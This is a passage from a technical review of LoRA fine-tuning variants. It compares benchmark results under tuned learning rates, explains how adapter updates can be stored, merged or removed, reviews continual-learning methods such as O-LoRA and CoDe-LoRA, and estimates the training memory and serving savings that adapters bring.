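At a learning rate of 0.00005, every variant in the table beats LoRA on GSM8K, by 1.7 to 4.6 points. A paper that tested only this rate could have reported any of them as an improvement. When each method uses its best rate, only LoRA+ and RandLoRA beat LoRA, and their lead is 0.08 points, or one problem.

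RandLoRA did better on code, leading by 2.1 points, or three to four problems. It adds up many fixed random matrices and trains only the numbers that scale them, which allowed a rank of up to 1024 in this test. This is the best sign in the study that a higher rank can help without more trained weights. But RandLoRA took nearly three times as long to train as LoRA.

On GLUE, the best variant was RaSA, which shares part of each adapter across all layers. It averaged 81.4, compared with 79.7 for LoRA. More than half of that lead comes from WNLI, a test with only 71 questions, on which RaSA scored 56.34%. Several models whose training had collapsed got the same score, presumably by giving one answer to every question.

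The study by He and colleagues used a single random seed for each setting, and its margin of error on GSM8K is more than a point. Some variants were also still improving at the highest learning rate tested. HiRA, which multiplies each base weight by the matching entry of BA to get the update, rose from 66.5% to 72.1% on GSM8K between the two highest learning rates and might have risen further. Still, the main result fits a review by Lee, Ko and colleagues, who found that most of the 64 papers they examined had not tuned the learning rate.

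Raising the rank of ordinary LoRA helped more than any redesign did at rank 8. With rank 128 and α at twice the rank, LoRA's best scores rose to 76.6% on GSM8K and 51.3% on HumanEval. rsLoRA scored 75.7% and 51.6% at the same rank, so its scaling rule made little difference once both methods had a good learning rate. The rank-128 adapter has about 335 million weights, 16 times as many as the rank-8 adapter, but an operator can still detach it.

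He and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning, so their study doesn't measure how much of the gap remains. Qu and colleagues ran the closest comparison. They trained Llama-2-7B on 100,000 examples from each of the same two datasets and searched for a learning rate for each method. The scores are averages over three runs with Adam.

| Test | LoRA, rank 8 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 59.6 | 61.7 |
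| HumanEval | 27.9 | 35.6 |
| Commonsense | 67.4 | 67.5 |

The gap in code is 7.7 points, or about 13 problems. In He and colleagues' study, redesigning the adapter gained at most 2.1 points, and raising its rank gained at most 3.1. These figures come from a different model, so they can't be subtracted directly from the gap, but they give little reason to expect a new adapter design alone to close it.

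### Which updates a developer can still remove

An update's rank does not determine how much space it takes up. Whether an update can be removed depends mainly on what the developer has kept. The table compares the methods, assuming the developer still has the base model.

| Method | Rank of W' − W | What to store for each update |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rsLoRA, LoRA+, LoFT | At most r | A and B |
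| PiSSA | At most 2r | A and B, before and after training |
| MoRA, QuanTA | Can be much higher than r | The small trained tables |
| DoRA | Usually full | A, B and the column lengths m |
| ReLoRA | At most r times the number of rounds | Every round's A and B, or a full-size difference |
| GaLore, full fine-tuning | Up to full | A full set of weights or a full-size difference |

rsLoRA, LoRA+ and LoFT all end with an ordinary adapter, because they change only its multiplier or how it learns. MoRA and QuanTA also add their update to W, so leaving it out restores the base model exactly.

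PiSSA looks harder to remove because its frozen part is no longer W. He and colleagues write that storing only the trained adapter becomes infeasible with such methods, since the base weights need the same alteration whenever someone loads it. *PiSSA* offers a way round this, which is to store the change relative to the original weights:

W' − W = BA − B₀A₀

The products BA and B₀A₀ each have rank at most r. Placing B and −B₀ side by side, and A on top of A₀, gives a single adapter of rank 2r that attaches to the unmodified W. This adapter is twice as large, but it lets one base model work with several PiSSA adapters alongside LoRA ones. The developer must save B₀ and A₀ or be able to recompute them. The same conversion works for MiLoRA and LoRA-GA.

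DoRA can't become a low-rank adapter in this way. If D is the diagonal matrix that rescales the columns, the total change is

W' − W = W(D − I) + (α/r)BAD

where I is the identity matrix, which would leave every column as it was. The second term has low rank, but the first changes the length of potentially every column of W and can have as high a rank as W itself. Even so, the adapter is small. For Llama-3.1-8B at rank 8, DoRA trains 22.4 million weights and LoRA 21.0 million. If the server keeps them separate, it can switch DoRA off and use W again. It just needs software that applies the rescaling as well as the usual low-rank path.

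A developer can keep ReLoRA's updates separate from the base model by saving each round's A and B and stacking them into one larger adapter. He et al. point out that merging changes the base weights, so the developer otherwise has to save the full altered weights after training. Five rounds at rank 8 give a stacked adapter of rank 40, which is still small. After 256 such rounds, the stacked adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix would have rank 2048 and be as large as the matrix, so stacking saves no space in the long runs where a high total rank might be useful.

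### Undoing a full update

A developer who kept the old weights can undo any full update, so adapters have no special advantage in going back to the base model. The developer can also store the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights, W' − W, and add it to W to recreate the fine-tuned model.

However, the stored difference takes up about 14 gigabytes for Llama-2-7B at 16 bits per weight, compared with about 80 megabytes for a rank-16 adapter and 1.3 gigabytes for a rank-256 adapter. Keeping only the strongest components would save little space if the developer wanted an accurate copy. Biderman and colleagues needed more than 1,500 components to capture 90% of the variance in one attention matrix, and storing just 1,500 takes 12.3 million numbers, nearly three quarters as many as the matrix contains.

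Dense updates are also harder to switch for each request because they are large. The server has to either hold a full-size set of weights for every version or load one whenever a request needs it.

Withdrawing one update while keeping later ones is harder. Suppose a weight starts at 5, a first full update raises it to 7, and a second lowers it to 6. Restoring the old copy returns the weight to 5 but discards both updates. If the developer has stored the differences, subtracting the first one gives 4. But the second update was learned with the weight at 7, and nobody has trained or tested the model with it at 4. The second update may have relied on something the model learned from the first.

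If the developer instead trains two adapters separately on the base model, each starts training with the weight at 5, so an operator can delete the first and still run the second exactly as it was trained. This independence comes from the order of training as much as from the adapter's shape. An adapter trained on top of an already merged adapter has the same problem as a second full update, and a developer could in principle start every full update from the original weights. But each would then be a separate full-size model, and using two together would still mean adding updates that had never been trained together. Small adapters make it practical to keep every update separate from the start.

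### Subtracting a merged adapter

Subtracting a merged adapter should restore W, but rounding can prevent an exact match. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only two to three significant decimal digits. The gaps between representable values widen as numbers get larger, so a weight can lose detail when the adapter increases its size.

The effect is easy to see with exactly three significant digits:

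| Original weight | Adapter's change | Stored after merging | After subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23 | +0.004 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 9.98 | +0.06 | 10.0 | 9.94 |
| 0.00123 | +0.5 | 0.501 | 0.00100 |

In the first row, the change is lost to rounding, so merging loses the update but subtracting still returns the original weight. In the second, the sum is 10.04, which rounds to 10.0, and subtracting 0.06 gives 9.94 instead of 9.98. In the third, the merged weight can't hold the original's last digits. Most weights should be restored exactly if the adapter's changes are small and the program subtracts the same values it added. The errors mainly affect weights that the adapter made much larger, especially those that began near zero.

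Merging an adapter into a model compressed to 4 bits per weight can cause larger errors. Each weight then has only 16 possible values, which depend on a scale shared by a small block of weights. If the adapter changes the largest weight in a block, the scale changes for the whole block, and subtracting the adapter may not restore the old values.

Repeated merging can add rounding errors, because each merge starts from weights that have already been rounded. A developer who needs the exact base model back should keep an untouched copy and rebuild the merged weights from it whenever they add or remove an adapter.

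## What happens when a model accumulates many adapters?

A developer who updates a model with a new adapter every month has twelve after a year and has to decide what to do with them. The developer can merge each adapter into the model's weights before training the next, keep all the adapters and add their outputs together, or keep them all but run only one for each request. The developer can also go back to the base model each time and train a single adapter on all the data so far.

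| Option | Learning new material | Keeping earlier updates | Removing one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge each adapter, then train the next | Can build on earlier updates | Later adapters may damage them | Difficult, because later adapters may depend on it |
| Keep all adapters and add them | Can build on earlier updates | Later adapters may damage them | Easy to delete, but later adapters may depend on it |
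| Keep all adapters and run one per request | Each adapter learns alone | No damage | Simple and exact |
| Retrain one adapter on all the data | Learns from everything together | Little damage | Retrain without that update's data |

Merging and adding produce the same model. After t updates, either one gives

Wₜ = W + (α/r)(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + BₜAₜ)

A new adapter starts with B at zero, so training also begins from the same weights whether the earlier adapters are merged or kept separate. Apart from rounding, the model therefore learns and forgets equally under both options, which differ only in whether the developer still has the separate parts.

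Retraining on all the data with each update takes the most compute. If each update brings one batch of the same size, the twentieth retraining covers 20 batches, and all 20 retrainings together cover 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 batches. Training each adapter only on its own data would cover 20 batches in total. Retraining also requires the developer to keep all the old data.

### Why later adapters depend on earlier ones

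Suppose a developer trains one adapter on the vocabulary of insurance, then trains another on top of it to settle claims. The claims data is full of insurance terms, but the model already predicts those well, so training is unlikely to store them again in the second adapter. If the developer deletes the vocabulary adapter, the claims adapter may fail because it never learned the terms.

The adapters also depend on each other through the model's layers. In layer 10, the claims adapter learned to respond to inputs that the vocabulary adapter had altered in layers 1 to 9, so deleting the vocabulary adapter changes those inputs.

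Training every adapter directly on the base model avoids this problem, but adding them together afterwards can lower scores on earlier tasks. *CoDe-LoRA* (Liu, Fang and He, 2026) reports a drop of 20.2 points with LoRAHub, a method that merges separately trained adapters, compared with 0.2 points when the researchers kept the adapters separate and chose one for each input.

### Six tasks in a row

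Shuttleworth and colleagues tested repeated merging by training RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks in turn, including judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and checking factual claims (FEVER). After each task, they merged the LoRA adapter into the model and started a new one. Before testing each task, they retrained its head, the small final layer that turns the model's output into a label. The scores therefore measure how much information about the task remained in the rest of the model, not whether the old classifier still worked.

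LoRA and full fine-tuning were equally accurate on MNLI after the first task. As training continued on new tasks, LoRA forgot the earlier ones faster than full fine-tuning did at every rank, and the lowest ranks did worst. The same researchers had found the opposite after training on a single task, when LoRA forgot less. They attribute the faster forgetting to intruder dimensions, the strong unfamiliar directions that LoRA adds to the weights. Each new task added more of them, while full fine-tuning added hardly any. That explanation is plausible, but weakening the accumulated intruder dimensions and checking whether performance on the old tasks recovered would test it more directly.

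The result may not hold for large language models, because RoBERTa-base has only 125 million weights and classifies text instead of generating it. Its matrices are also only 768 wide, so a few strong new directions probably disturb them more than they would a matrix 4096 wide.

The result also applies only to adapters that remain in use together. If the researchers had kept the six adapters separate and trained each on the base model, they could have run the MNLI adapter alone and recovered its original score.

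*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* appears to contradict them, but its LoRA models had learned very little that they could forget. When BERT learned four tasks in a row, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.6 points with LoRA and 19.9 points with full fine-tuning. Adding the lost points back to the final scores gives an average accuracy just after training on each task of about 60% for LoRA and 79% for full fine-tuning. Always giving the most common label would also score about 60% on these four tests. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.00002, which is probably much too low for LoRA.

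### Keeping adapters out of each other's way

Several methods try to stop a new adapter from disturbing the earlier ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, introduced O-LoRA, which adds all the adapters together but pushes each new one to use different directions. The rows of A are the input directions that an adapter responds to. If the rows of a new matrix Aₜ are at right angles to those of an earlier matrix Aᵢ, the product AᵢAₜᵀ is zero. O-LoRA therefore trains the new adapter to minimise

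loss + λ Σ ‖AᵢAₜᵀ‖²

The sum runs over all earlier adapters, the squared double bars denote the sum of the squared entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Wang and colleagues tested O-LoRA on T5-large, an older model with about 0.7 billion weights. They used one sequence of four text-classification tasks and another of 15 varied tasks with 1,000 training examples each. Du, Cheng and colleagues (2024) later used the same sequences in *Unlocking Continual Learning Abilities in Language Models* and got very different scores for the simplest methods. The table gives the average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training.

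| Method | 4 tasks, Wang et al. | 4 tasks, Du et al. | 15 tasks, Wang et al. | 15 tasks, Du et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 28.5 | 75.7 | 7.4 | 68.3 |
| One adapter, trained on each task in turn | 43.7 | 67.9 | 1.6 | 46.0 |
| A new adapter for each task, all added | 66.4 | 68.8 | 61.2 | 64.7 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 75.8 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| One adapter, replaying 2% of old data | – | 74.5 | – | 75.2 |
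| One model trained on all tasks at once | 80.0 | – | 76.5 | – |

O-LoRA clearly improves on adding ordinary adapters. But by Du and colleagues' figures, full fine-tuning scored only 0.1 points lower than O-LoRA after four tasks and 1.3 points lower after 15. The two teams' scores for full fine-tuning differ widely, probably because they used different training settings. This matters because later work, including the CoDe-LoRA comparison, still uses the lower scores as its baseline.

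Replaying a little old data worked better than O-LoRA on the long sequence. A single adapter that also trained on 2% of past examples scored 75.2, nearly as high as a model trained on all 15 tasks at once. O-LoRA is designed for developers who can't use replay because they aren't allowed to keep old data.

O-LoRA also preserved more of the model's general knowledge. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to follow instructions and then on the four classification tasks. Its MMLU exam score fell from 37.5 to 23.3 with one adapter reused for every task, which is no better than guessing. The score fell to 28.6 with a new adapter for each task and to 33.6 with O-LoRA.

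#### Avoiding old inputs

O-LoRA's penalty can't guarantee that a new adapter won't affect old tasks. The old and new adapters may respond to directions at right angles to each other, but an input from an old task can have a component along both. *InfLoRA* (Liang and Li, 2024) addresses this by comparing the new adapter with the old tasks' inputs rather than with the old adapters.

InfLoRA runs the new task's data through the model and collects each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix H. It also keeps a matrix M, whose columns describe the main input directions of all earlier tasks. It removes those directions from the new inputs:

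Ĥ = H − MMᵀH

InfLoRA then takes the r strongest directions of Ĥ as the rows of A, freezes A, and trains only B. As with LoRA-Null, Ax is zero for any old input x in the span of the directions in M, so the new adapter doesn't change the layer's output for that input.

Liang and Li tested InfLoRA on an image classifier. They divided 200 kinds of object into 5, 10 or 20 tasks and trained the classifier on one task after another.

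| Method | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in sequence without protection | 58.7 | 46.1 | 34.6 |
| InfLoRA with random directions in A | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.2 |
| InfLoRA | 77.5 | 75.7 | 71.0 |
| Training on all classes together | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 |

Choosing the directions carefully rather than at random added 5 points with 5 tasks and 15 points with 20. But InfLoRA also fell further behind training on all classes together as the number of tasks grew. These scores are weak evidence about language models, whose inputs are far more varied and may leave fewer directions unused.

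InfLoRA merges each adapter after training, so the model doesn't grow, but removing an earlier task then requires a saved copy of its adapter. *Towards Continual Motion-Language Agents* (2026) describes a version of O-LoRA that also merges every adapter, then discards it. Training still requires a copy of every old A to calculate the penalty, so storage grows by about half an adapter per task. Those copies can't be used to undo a merge without the matching B.

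#### Newer versions of O-LoRA

The newer methods reduce forgetting further, but sometimes learn new tasks less well. With the method in *Dynamic Orthogonal Continual Fine-tuning for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgettings* (2025), scores on earlier tasks fell by 0.6 points over the short sequence and 3.4 over the long one, compared with 1.9 and 5.2 for O-LoRA, but the model learned each new task slightly less well.

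Liu and colleagues argue that this drawback is built into O-LoRA's approach, because related tasks should share some directions and a strict penalty stops a new adapter from reusing them. They trained T5-large with and without the penalty and tested it on each new task before training it on that task. The average score was 43.7 with the penalty and 49.5 without it. The penalty seems to reduce how much earlier tasks help with later ones, although this comparison used a single task order and random seed.

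### Twenty updates to a language model

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, ran a longer sequence on a newer model. They taught Qwen3-4B 20 invented facts one at a time, such as that a certain metal melts when it gets cold. For each fact, they trained a rank-16 adapter and merged it into the model before starting the next. They then asked new questions about the first 19 facts. Some questions required the model to apply a fact, not just repeat it.

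The model answered 46% of these questions correctly when the training for each fact included 24 varied examples, and 1% when the training only repeated the same statement in two formats. For a second set of facts, the figures were 37% and 3%.

The adapters had ample capacity. Each rank-16 adapter on this model has about 33 million weights and had to store a single fact. Pletenev and colleagues fitted thousands of facts into a rank-1 adapter by training on them together. Their test was easier, but the contrast suggests that the losses came from learning the facts in sequence.

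How well the model retained a fact depended mainly on how the researchers trained the later ones. In a separate experiment, they taught the model one fact and then ten more. The model still answered 44 to 48% of the questions about the first fact when they taught the later ten with varied examples, but 8 to 9% when they used repeated statements. Changing the training for the first fact made no clear difference. Repeating one sentence also changed the weights more than varied examples did, so the size of the later updates may explain part of the gap.

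Some of the lost facts remained partly stored in the weights. When the model could no longer use a fact taught by repetition at all, the original statement typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. About two thirds of the model's wrong answers contained material from a later fact. The later updates seem to have redirected the model's answers without fully erasing the earlier facts.

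#### Why O-LoRA made little difference

O'Neill and colleagues repeated the experiment with all the adapters kept separate and added together, with and without O-LoRA's penalty. On questions that required applying or combining facts, the model scored 45.6% with merged adapters, 44.4% with added ones and 46.7% with O-LoRA. These differences are too small to favour any method. Merging and adding gave similar scores, as the formula predicts, although the merged adapters also covered more of the model's matrices.

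The penalty had little overlap to remove. On a scale where 0 means that two adapters respond to completely separate directions and 1 means that they respond to the same ones, it reduced the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029. But Qwen3-4B's input lists are 2,560 numbers long, so two random sets of 16 directions would overlap by 16/2,560, or about 0.006. The adapters were almost as separate as random ones even without the penalty, so shared input directions probably didn't cause the forgetting.

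The updates also damaged general ability. After the model was taught 20 facts with varied examples, its score on 100 unrelated questions in mathematics, general knowledge and following a format fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. A developer who tested only the new facts would miss this drop.

Wang and colleagues say that sequences of hundreds of tasks still need to be studied. The longest sequence in these language-model experiments is the 20 facts, and each fact is far smaller than a typical monthly update. The experiments therefore don't show how a large model would perform after several dozen substantial updates.

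### Choosing an adapter for each request

If only one adapter runs at a time, a new adapter can't damage an old one. The difficulty is choosing the right adapter for each request. Liu and colleagues use a simple router. For each task, it uses the frozen base model to convert ten training examples into lists of numbers, then averages the lists. It converts each request the same way and picks the adapter whose average is most similar. Training more adapters doesn't change these averages, because the base model never changes.

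CoDe-LoRA also keeps a shared adapter that combines material from all tasks. If no average has a cosine similarity above 0.75 with the request, the system uses the shared adapter instead. The table compares O-LoRA with CoDe-LoRA and each of CoDe-LoRA's two parts.

| Model | Tasks | O-LoRA | Shared adapter only | Routed adapters only | CoDe-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 4 | 75.8 | 75.6 | 79.3 | 80.4 |
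| T5-large | 15 | 69.6 | 65.0 | 76.5 | 79.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4 | 77.0 | 73.0 | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15 | 67.8 | 59.6 | 73.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 80.4 | 78.9 | 81.7 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 15 | 83.3 | 77.5 | 84.9 | 85.1 |

Routed adapters beat O-LoRA in every row, but on the newest model, Qwen3.5-4B, they led by less than 2 points. Most of CoDe-LoRA's advantage came from routing, and the shared adapter added at most 2.6 points in these tests. CoDe-LoRA also corrects the scores it gives to possible labels, which could explain some of its lead in classification.

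Routing mistakes seem to lower scores only slightly here. With T5-large, a system that was always given the correct task scored 81.4 on four tasks and 77.5 on 15, 1 to 2 points more than the router. But the tasks are easy to tell apart because each comes with its own instructions. Real requests often have no such instructions, and some need two adapters at once. Liu and colleagues expect routing to become less reliable when tasks overlap heavily.

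A router trained on each new task can also get worse at earlier ones. With MoLE-CIE, an earlier system that routes among adapters, scores on previous tasks fell by as much as 17.8 points in a set of mostly text-writing tests. The routed adapters in CoDe-LoRA showed no measurable loss.

Routed adapters are also the easiest to remove. If each was trained on the base model alone, an operator can delete one, along with its average, without changing the others. Adapters are harder to separate in the full CoDe-LoRA system because it trains each one on top of a shared adapter, which it rebuilds from the stored adapters when it answers. Deleting an early adapter could therefore change what later ones rely on. The rebuilding also makes the system about 1.4 times slower than O-LoRA.

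### Combining everything into one small adapter

A developer can avoid a growing collection of adapters by merging each new one into a single adapter of fixed size. *Merge before Forget* (Qiao and Mahdavi, 2025) proposes a way to do this while leaving the base model unchanged. The new adapter starts from directions extracted from the previous one, and a scaling rule balances the two when they merge. The developer needs to store only the combined adapter and the one currently in training, regardless of the number of tasks.

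An operator can still switch off all the updates together but can't remove just one. The adapter's fixed size may also limit how much it retains. In Liu and colleagues' tests, which used a different merging method, the shared adapter alone scored 3 to 11 points lower than the routed adapters after four tasks and 7 to 14 points lower after 15.

### When the adapters outgrow the model

A collection of small adapters eventually becomes as large as the model. A rank-64 adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix has 524,288 weights, exactly one thirty-second as many as the matrix. After 32 updates, the adapters together hold as many weights as the matrix itself. For any square matrix of width d, this happens after

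d / 2r

adapters of rank r. For d = 4096, that is 128 adapters at rank 16 but only eight at rank 256. With monthly updates, rank-64 adapters would reach this point in two years and eight months. Li and colleagues put a typical adapter at 1 to 2% of the model's size, which gives a break-even point of 50 to 100 adapters.

Beyond that point, storing the adapters' sum as one full-size matrix takes less space than storing them separately. The sum of 32 rank-64 adapters is also less flexible than a full update of the same size, because its rank can't exceed 2048. If a server runs all 32 without merging them, it does about twice as much computation for that matrix. The operator can avoid the extra computation by keeping the separate adapters in storage and running a merged copy.

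Adapters still take up much less space than a full model for each update. In *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyngset, Raanaas and colleagues (2026) calculated the savings for a small robot-control network of 2.7 megabytes. Fifty fully fine-tuned copies would take up 135.5 megabytes, while one base network with 50 rank-8 adapters takes up 9.5 megabytes. Together, the adapters are two and a half times the size of the base network, but the collection is still 93% smaller than the separate copies.

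O-LoRA is also limited by how many directions in a matrix can be at right angles to each other. With a width of 4096, 64 rank-64 adapters would use them all, and the next adapter would have to overlap with earlier ones. Liang and Li acknowledge that InfLoRA also has less room for each new task, and they slow the loss by describing the old tasks' inputs less exactly.

*Latent-LoRA* (2026) makes each adapter much smaller. All tasks share two fixed thin matrices, and each task trains only an r by r matrix between them. At rank 64 that is 4,096 weights, so it would take 4,096 adapters to hold as many weights as one 4096 by 4096 matrix. But every task is then limited to the same 64 input and 64 output directions. The method penalises interference between tasks and chooses among the adapters with a router that needs no gradient training.

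### Replacing the base model

All of an operator's adapters can become unusable at once when the base model changes. An adapter responds to particular patterns in the model's internal numbers, and a new model may represent the same information differently. If the new model's matrices have different dimensions, the old adapters won't fit. The app developer who complained about Apple's toolkit had to retrain the adapter every time the system model changed.

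How much work retraining takes depends on how the operator organised the updates. The operator can retrain separate adapters in parallel and skip any that nobody uses. If the adapters were merged one after another, the operator has to retrain them in the same order or replace them with a single run on all the data. In the CoDe-LoRA experiments, training took about 50 seconds per task on the long sequence, so replacing all 15 adapters would take less than 13 minutes on one graphics processor. Each of those adapters learned from only 1,000 examples, and the model has under a billion weights. With larger models and datasets, each adapter would take much longer to retrain, and the operator would also have to test each result and perhaps search for new learning rates.

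Full fine-tuning must also be repeated when the base model changes, because a full update is specific to the model it started from. In both cases the operator needs the original training data. Without it, the old model and its adapter could generate answers to train a new adapter. Zhu and colleagues' tiny adapter learned well from a model with a larger adapter, but both adapters used the same base model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the learning would transfer to a different one.

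Merging an adapter into a shared base model is a small upgrade to that model. If an operator merges a general update every month while customers keep their own adapters, those adapters run on weights they were not trained with. The operator can leave the shared model unchanged between major versions, or test every stored adapter after each merge.

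## What do adapters save in training and serving?

Retraining dozens of adapters for each new base model takes time and money, but usually less than repeating dozens of full updates. Adapters reduce the arithmetic of training by at most a third, and often by less in practice, but they reduce the memory it needs by much more. The largest saving can come after training, when many custom models with little traffic share one copy of the base model.

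### Arithmetic

Thinking Machines counted the operations needed to train on one token. For a square weight matrix W of width N, full fine-tuning has three steps:

- Multiply the input by W to get the output, which takes N² multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition).
- Pass the training signal back through W to the earlier layers, which takes another N².
- Work out how each entry of W should change, which takes N² more.

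The total is 3N². LoRA still needs the first two steps, because adapters in earlier layers learn from the signal that passes back through W. It skips the last step for W, which is frozen. For A and B, which have NR weights each at rank R, it carries out all three steps, at a cost of 3NR per matrix. The total is 2N² + 6NR, and as a share of full fine-tuning that is

(2N² + 6NR) / 3N² = 2/3 + 2R/N

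For a matrix 4096 wide, LoRA needs 67% of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256. The saving disappears when the rank reaches one-sixth of the width, or about 683. These figures exclude the work of comparing tokens with one another in the attention layers, which is the same for both methods and grows with the length of the text. In reinforcement learning, the model also has to generate its attempts, and an adapter doesn't reduce the computation needed for that.

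LoRA can train more slowly than full fine-tuning even though it needs less arithmetic. When Biderman and colleagues timed both methods on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, LoRA processed about 15% fewer tokens per second at the same batch size. By the formula, it should have processed up to 50% more. Higher ranks were slower, especially rank 512. Part of the slowdown is inherent in LoRA, which computes more intermediate results. But the researchers used Hugging Face's standard adapter library without optimising it, and they expected better code to narrow the gap.

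In Fireworks AI's three-task experiment, which used its own software, the full fine-tuning run that scored 4.29 points higher than the tuned rank-128 adapter used 8.6% more training compute. The formula predicts 37% more for a matrix 4096 wide. The 8.6% counts only the time the GPUs spent updating weights, not setup, saving checkpoints, evaluation or idle time. This evidence suggests that adapters won't make a training run much cheaper for a developer who can already afford the hardware for full fine-tuning.

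### Memory

Adapters save more memory than arithmetic because training stores several numbers for every weight that can change. With Adam and 32-bit numbers, each trained weight takes 16 bytes: 4 for the weight, 4 for its gradient and 8 for Adam's two running averages. A frozen weight needs no gradient or averages, and it can be stored in 2 bytes.

Biderman and colleagues calculated the memory needed to train a model with 7 billion weights. Full fine-tuning needs 7 billion × 16 bytes, or 112 gigabytes. Training an adapter with 1% as many weights needs 14 gigabytes for the frozen model and 1.12 for the adapter, or 15.12 in total. About a seventh of this reduction comes from storing the frozen weights at lower precision, in 2 bytes each. At 4 bytes each, the total would be 29.12 gigabytes. Larger adapters save less memory. At rank 256, Llama-2-7B's adapter has about 640 million weights, which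 brings the total to about 24 gigabytes.

The table extends the calculation to larger models. Dividing by 80 gigabytes, the memory of one H100, gives the smallest number of GPUs that could hold each training run.

| Model size | Full fine-tuning | Adapter (1% as many weights) | GPUs for full fine-tuning | GPUs for adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 112 GB | 15 GB | 2 | 1 |
| 70 billion | 1,120 GB | 151 GB | 14 | 2 |
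| 405 billion | 6,480 GB | 875 GB | 81 | 11 |

These are minimums because they leave out activations, the intermediate results that the program stores for each token until it has used them to compute gradients. Activations take up similar space under both methods and grow with batch size. In the H100 tests, LoRA lowered peak memory by about 40% with small batches but only about 15% with larger ones.

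The value of the memory saving depends on the hardware a developer already has. Full fine-tuning of the smallest model across eight GPUs needs 14 gigabytes on each, which fits easily, so the adapter's lower memory use brings little benefit. For the model with 70 billion weights, full fine-tuning would need 140 gigabytes per GPU and an adapter would need 18.9, so only the adapter fits on eight H100s.

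According to Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many GPUs as generating text with the same model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than generation does. A company that can run a model can therefore usually train an adapter for it on similar hardware.

### Models with a trillion weights

At the largest scale, full fine-tuning takes a cluster of GPUs that few developers own. In the conference talk *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale*, Jiang (2026) said that fully fine-tuning Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with 1.04 trillion weights, takes at least 288 A100s with 80 gigabytes each, 256 to train the model and 32 to generate its attempts. This is consistent with the memory needed for training, since 1.04 trillion weights at 16 bytes each take up 16.6 terabytes and 256 A100s hold 20.5. The figure is for texts of only about 4,000 tokens,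 with none of the GPUs' data moved to the computers' ordinary memory.

Newer chips and lower precision reduce the number of GPUs needed for full fine-tuning. Fireworks AI's *Own Your AI* reports full fine-tuning of Kimi K2.5, which also has about a trillion weights, on 64 B200s. Each B200 has more than twice the memory of an A100, and the company uses 8-bit numbers for part of the calculation.

The closest example for adapters is LMSYS's rank-32 run on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. The run used 64 GB300s, a still newer chip. The training program and the program that generated attempts took turns on the same GPUs. Memory use per GPU was about 155 gibibytes when training started and peaked at about 225 during generation, out of 277 available.

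| Model | Method | GPUs | Total GPU memory | Memory per trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Full, reinforcement learning | 288 A100s | 23 TB | 22 TB |
| Kimi K2.5 | Full | 64 B200s | about 12 TB | about 12 TB |
| Kimi K3 | Adapter, reinforcement learning | 64 GB300s | 19 TB | 7 TB |

The adapter run had the least memory for its model's size, but the three set-ups differ in too many ways for the table to isolate the adapter's effect. A calculation for a single model avoids those differences. At 16 bytes per weight, full fine-tuning of K3 would need about 45 terabytes, or at least 151 GB300s, before counting activations.

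The same calculation gives an even larger difference for K2. Jiang lists a rank-32 adapter for K2 at 32 billion weights, which is more than many whole models have. Training the adapter would take about 0.5 terabytes of memory, and the frozen model would take another 2.1. Together they would fit on about 33 A100s, compared with 208 for full fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning also requires the trainer to send its latest weights to the generating program after each update. With an adapter, the trainer can send only A and B. Jiang points out that it can also merge A and B into the base weights and send the whole model, which makes generation faster but requires sending far more data and loses some precision. LMSYS sent only the adapter, not K3's base weights. Developers who train all the weights can also reduce the amount of data they send. According to Fireworks AI, the coding company Cursor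 sent compressed weight changes to three or four clusters around the world instead of a full one-terabyte checkpoint each time.

Adapters also make it practical to sell training in small amounts, because customers can take turns on a shared pool of GPUs. Fireworks charges about $65 for a small reinforcement learning run on K3, with about 20 steps and 860,000 training tokens. At the company's list price of $10 per B200 per hour, $65 would rent a 64-GPU cluster for about six minutes.

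### How one batch can serve many adapters

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read all the weights from memory. Reading them takes much longer than the arithmetic for a single request, so the GPU can process many requests together in almost the same time as one. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) measured this on an A100. For short texts, going from one request to 32 lengthened each step from 11 to 13 milliseconds, so the GPU produced about 27 times as many tokens per second. For longer texts, the step went from 17 to 34 milliseconds, and tokens per second rose 16-fold.

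Batching normally requires every request to use the same weights. A hundred customers with a hundred fully fine-tuned models can't share a batch, and neither can customers whose adapters the operator has merged. If the adapters stay separate, however, most of the calculation is the same for everyone. For request i, which uses adapter j, the output of a layer is

yᵢ = Wxᵢ + (α/r)BⱼAⱼxᵢ

The GPU computes Wxᵢ for the whole batch together. Punica then sorts the requests by adapter and computes the much smaller second term for all the groups with two operations, one for A and one for B. Punica had 12 times the throughput of existing serving software on the same GPUs and added 2 milliseconds per token. The existing software could batch only requests for the same model, so the gain depends on traffic being spread over many adapters.

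Punica loads an adapter only when a request needs it. Copying one from main memory to the GPU took about 2 milliseconds, while a generation step takes around 30, so a new request can usually join the batch at the next step. The scheduler sends each new request to the busiest GPU that still has room, which leaves other GPUs empty so the operator can stop renting them.

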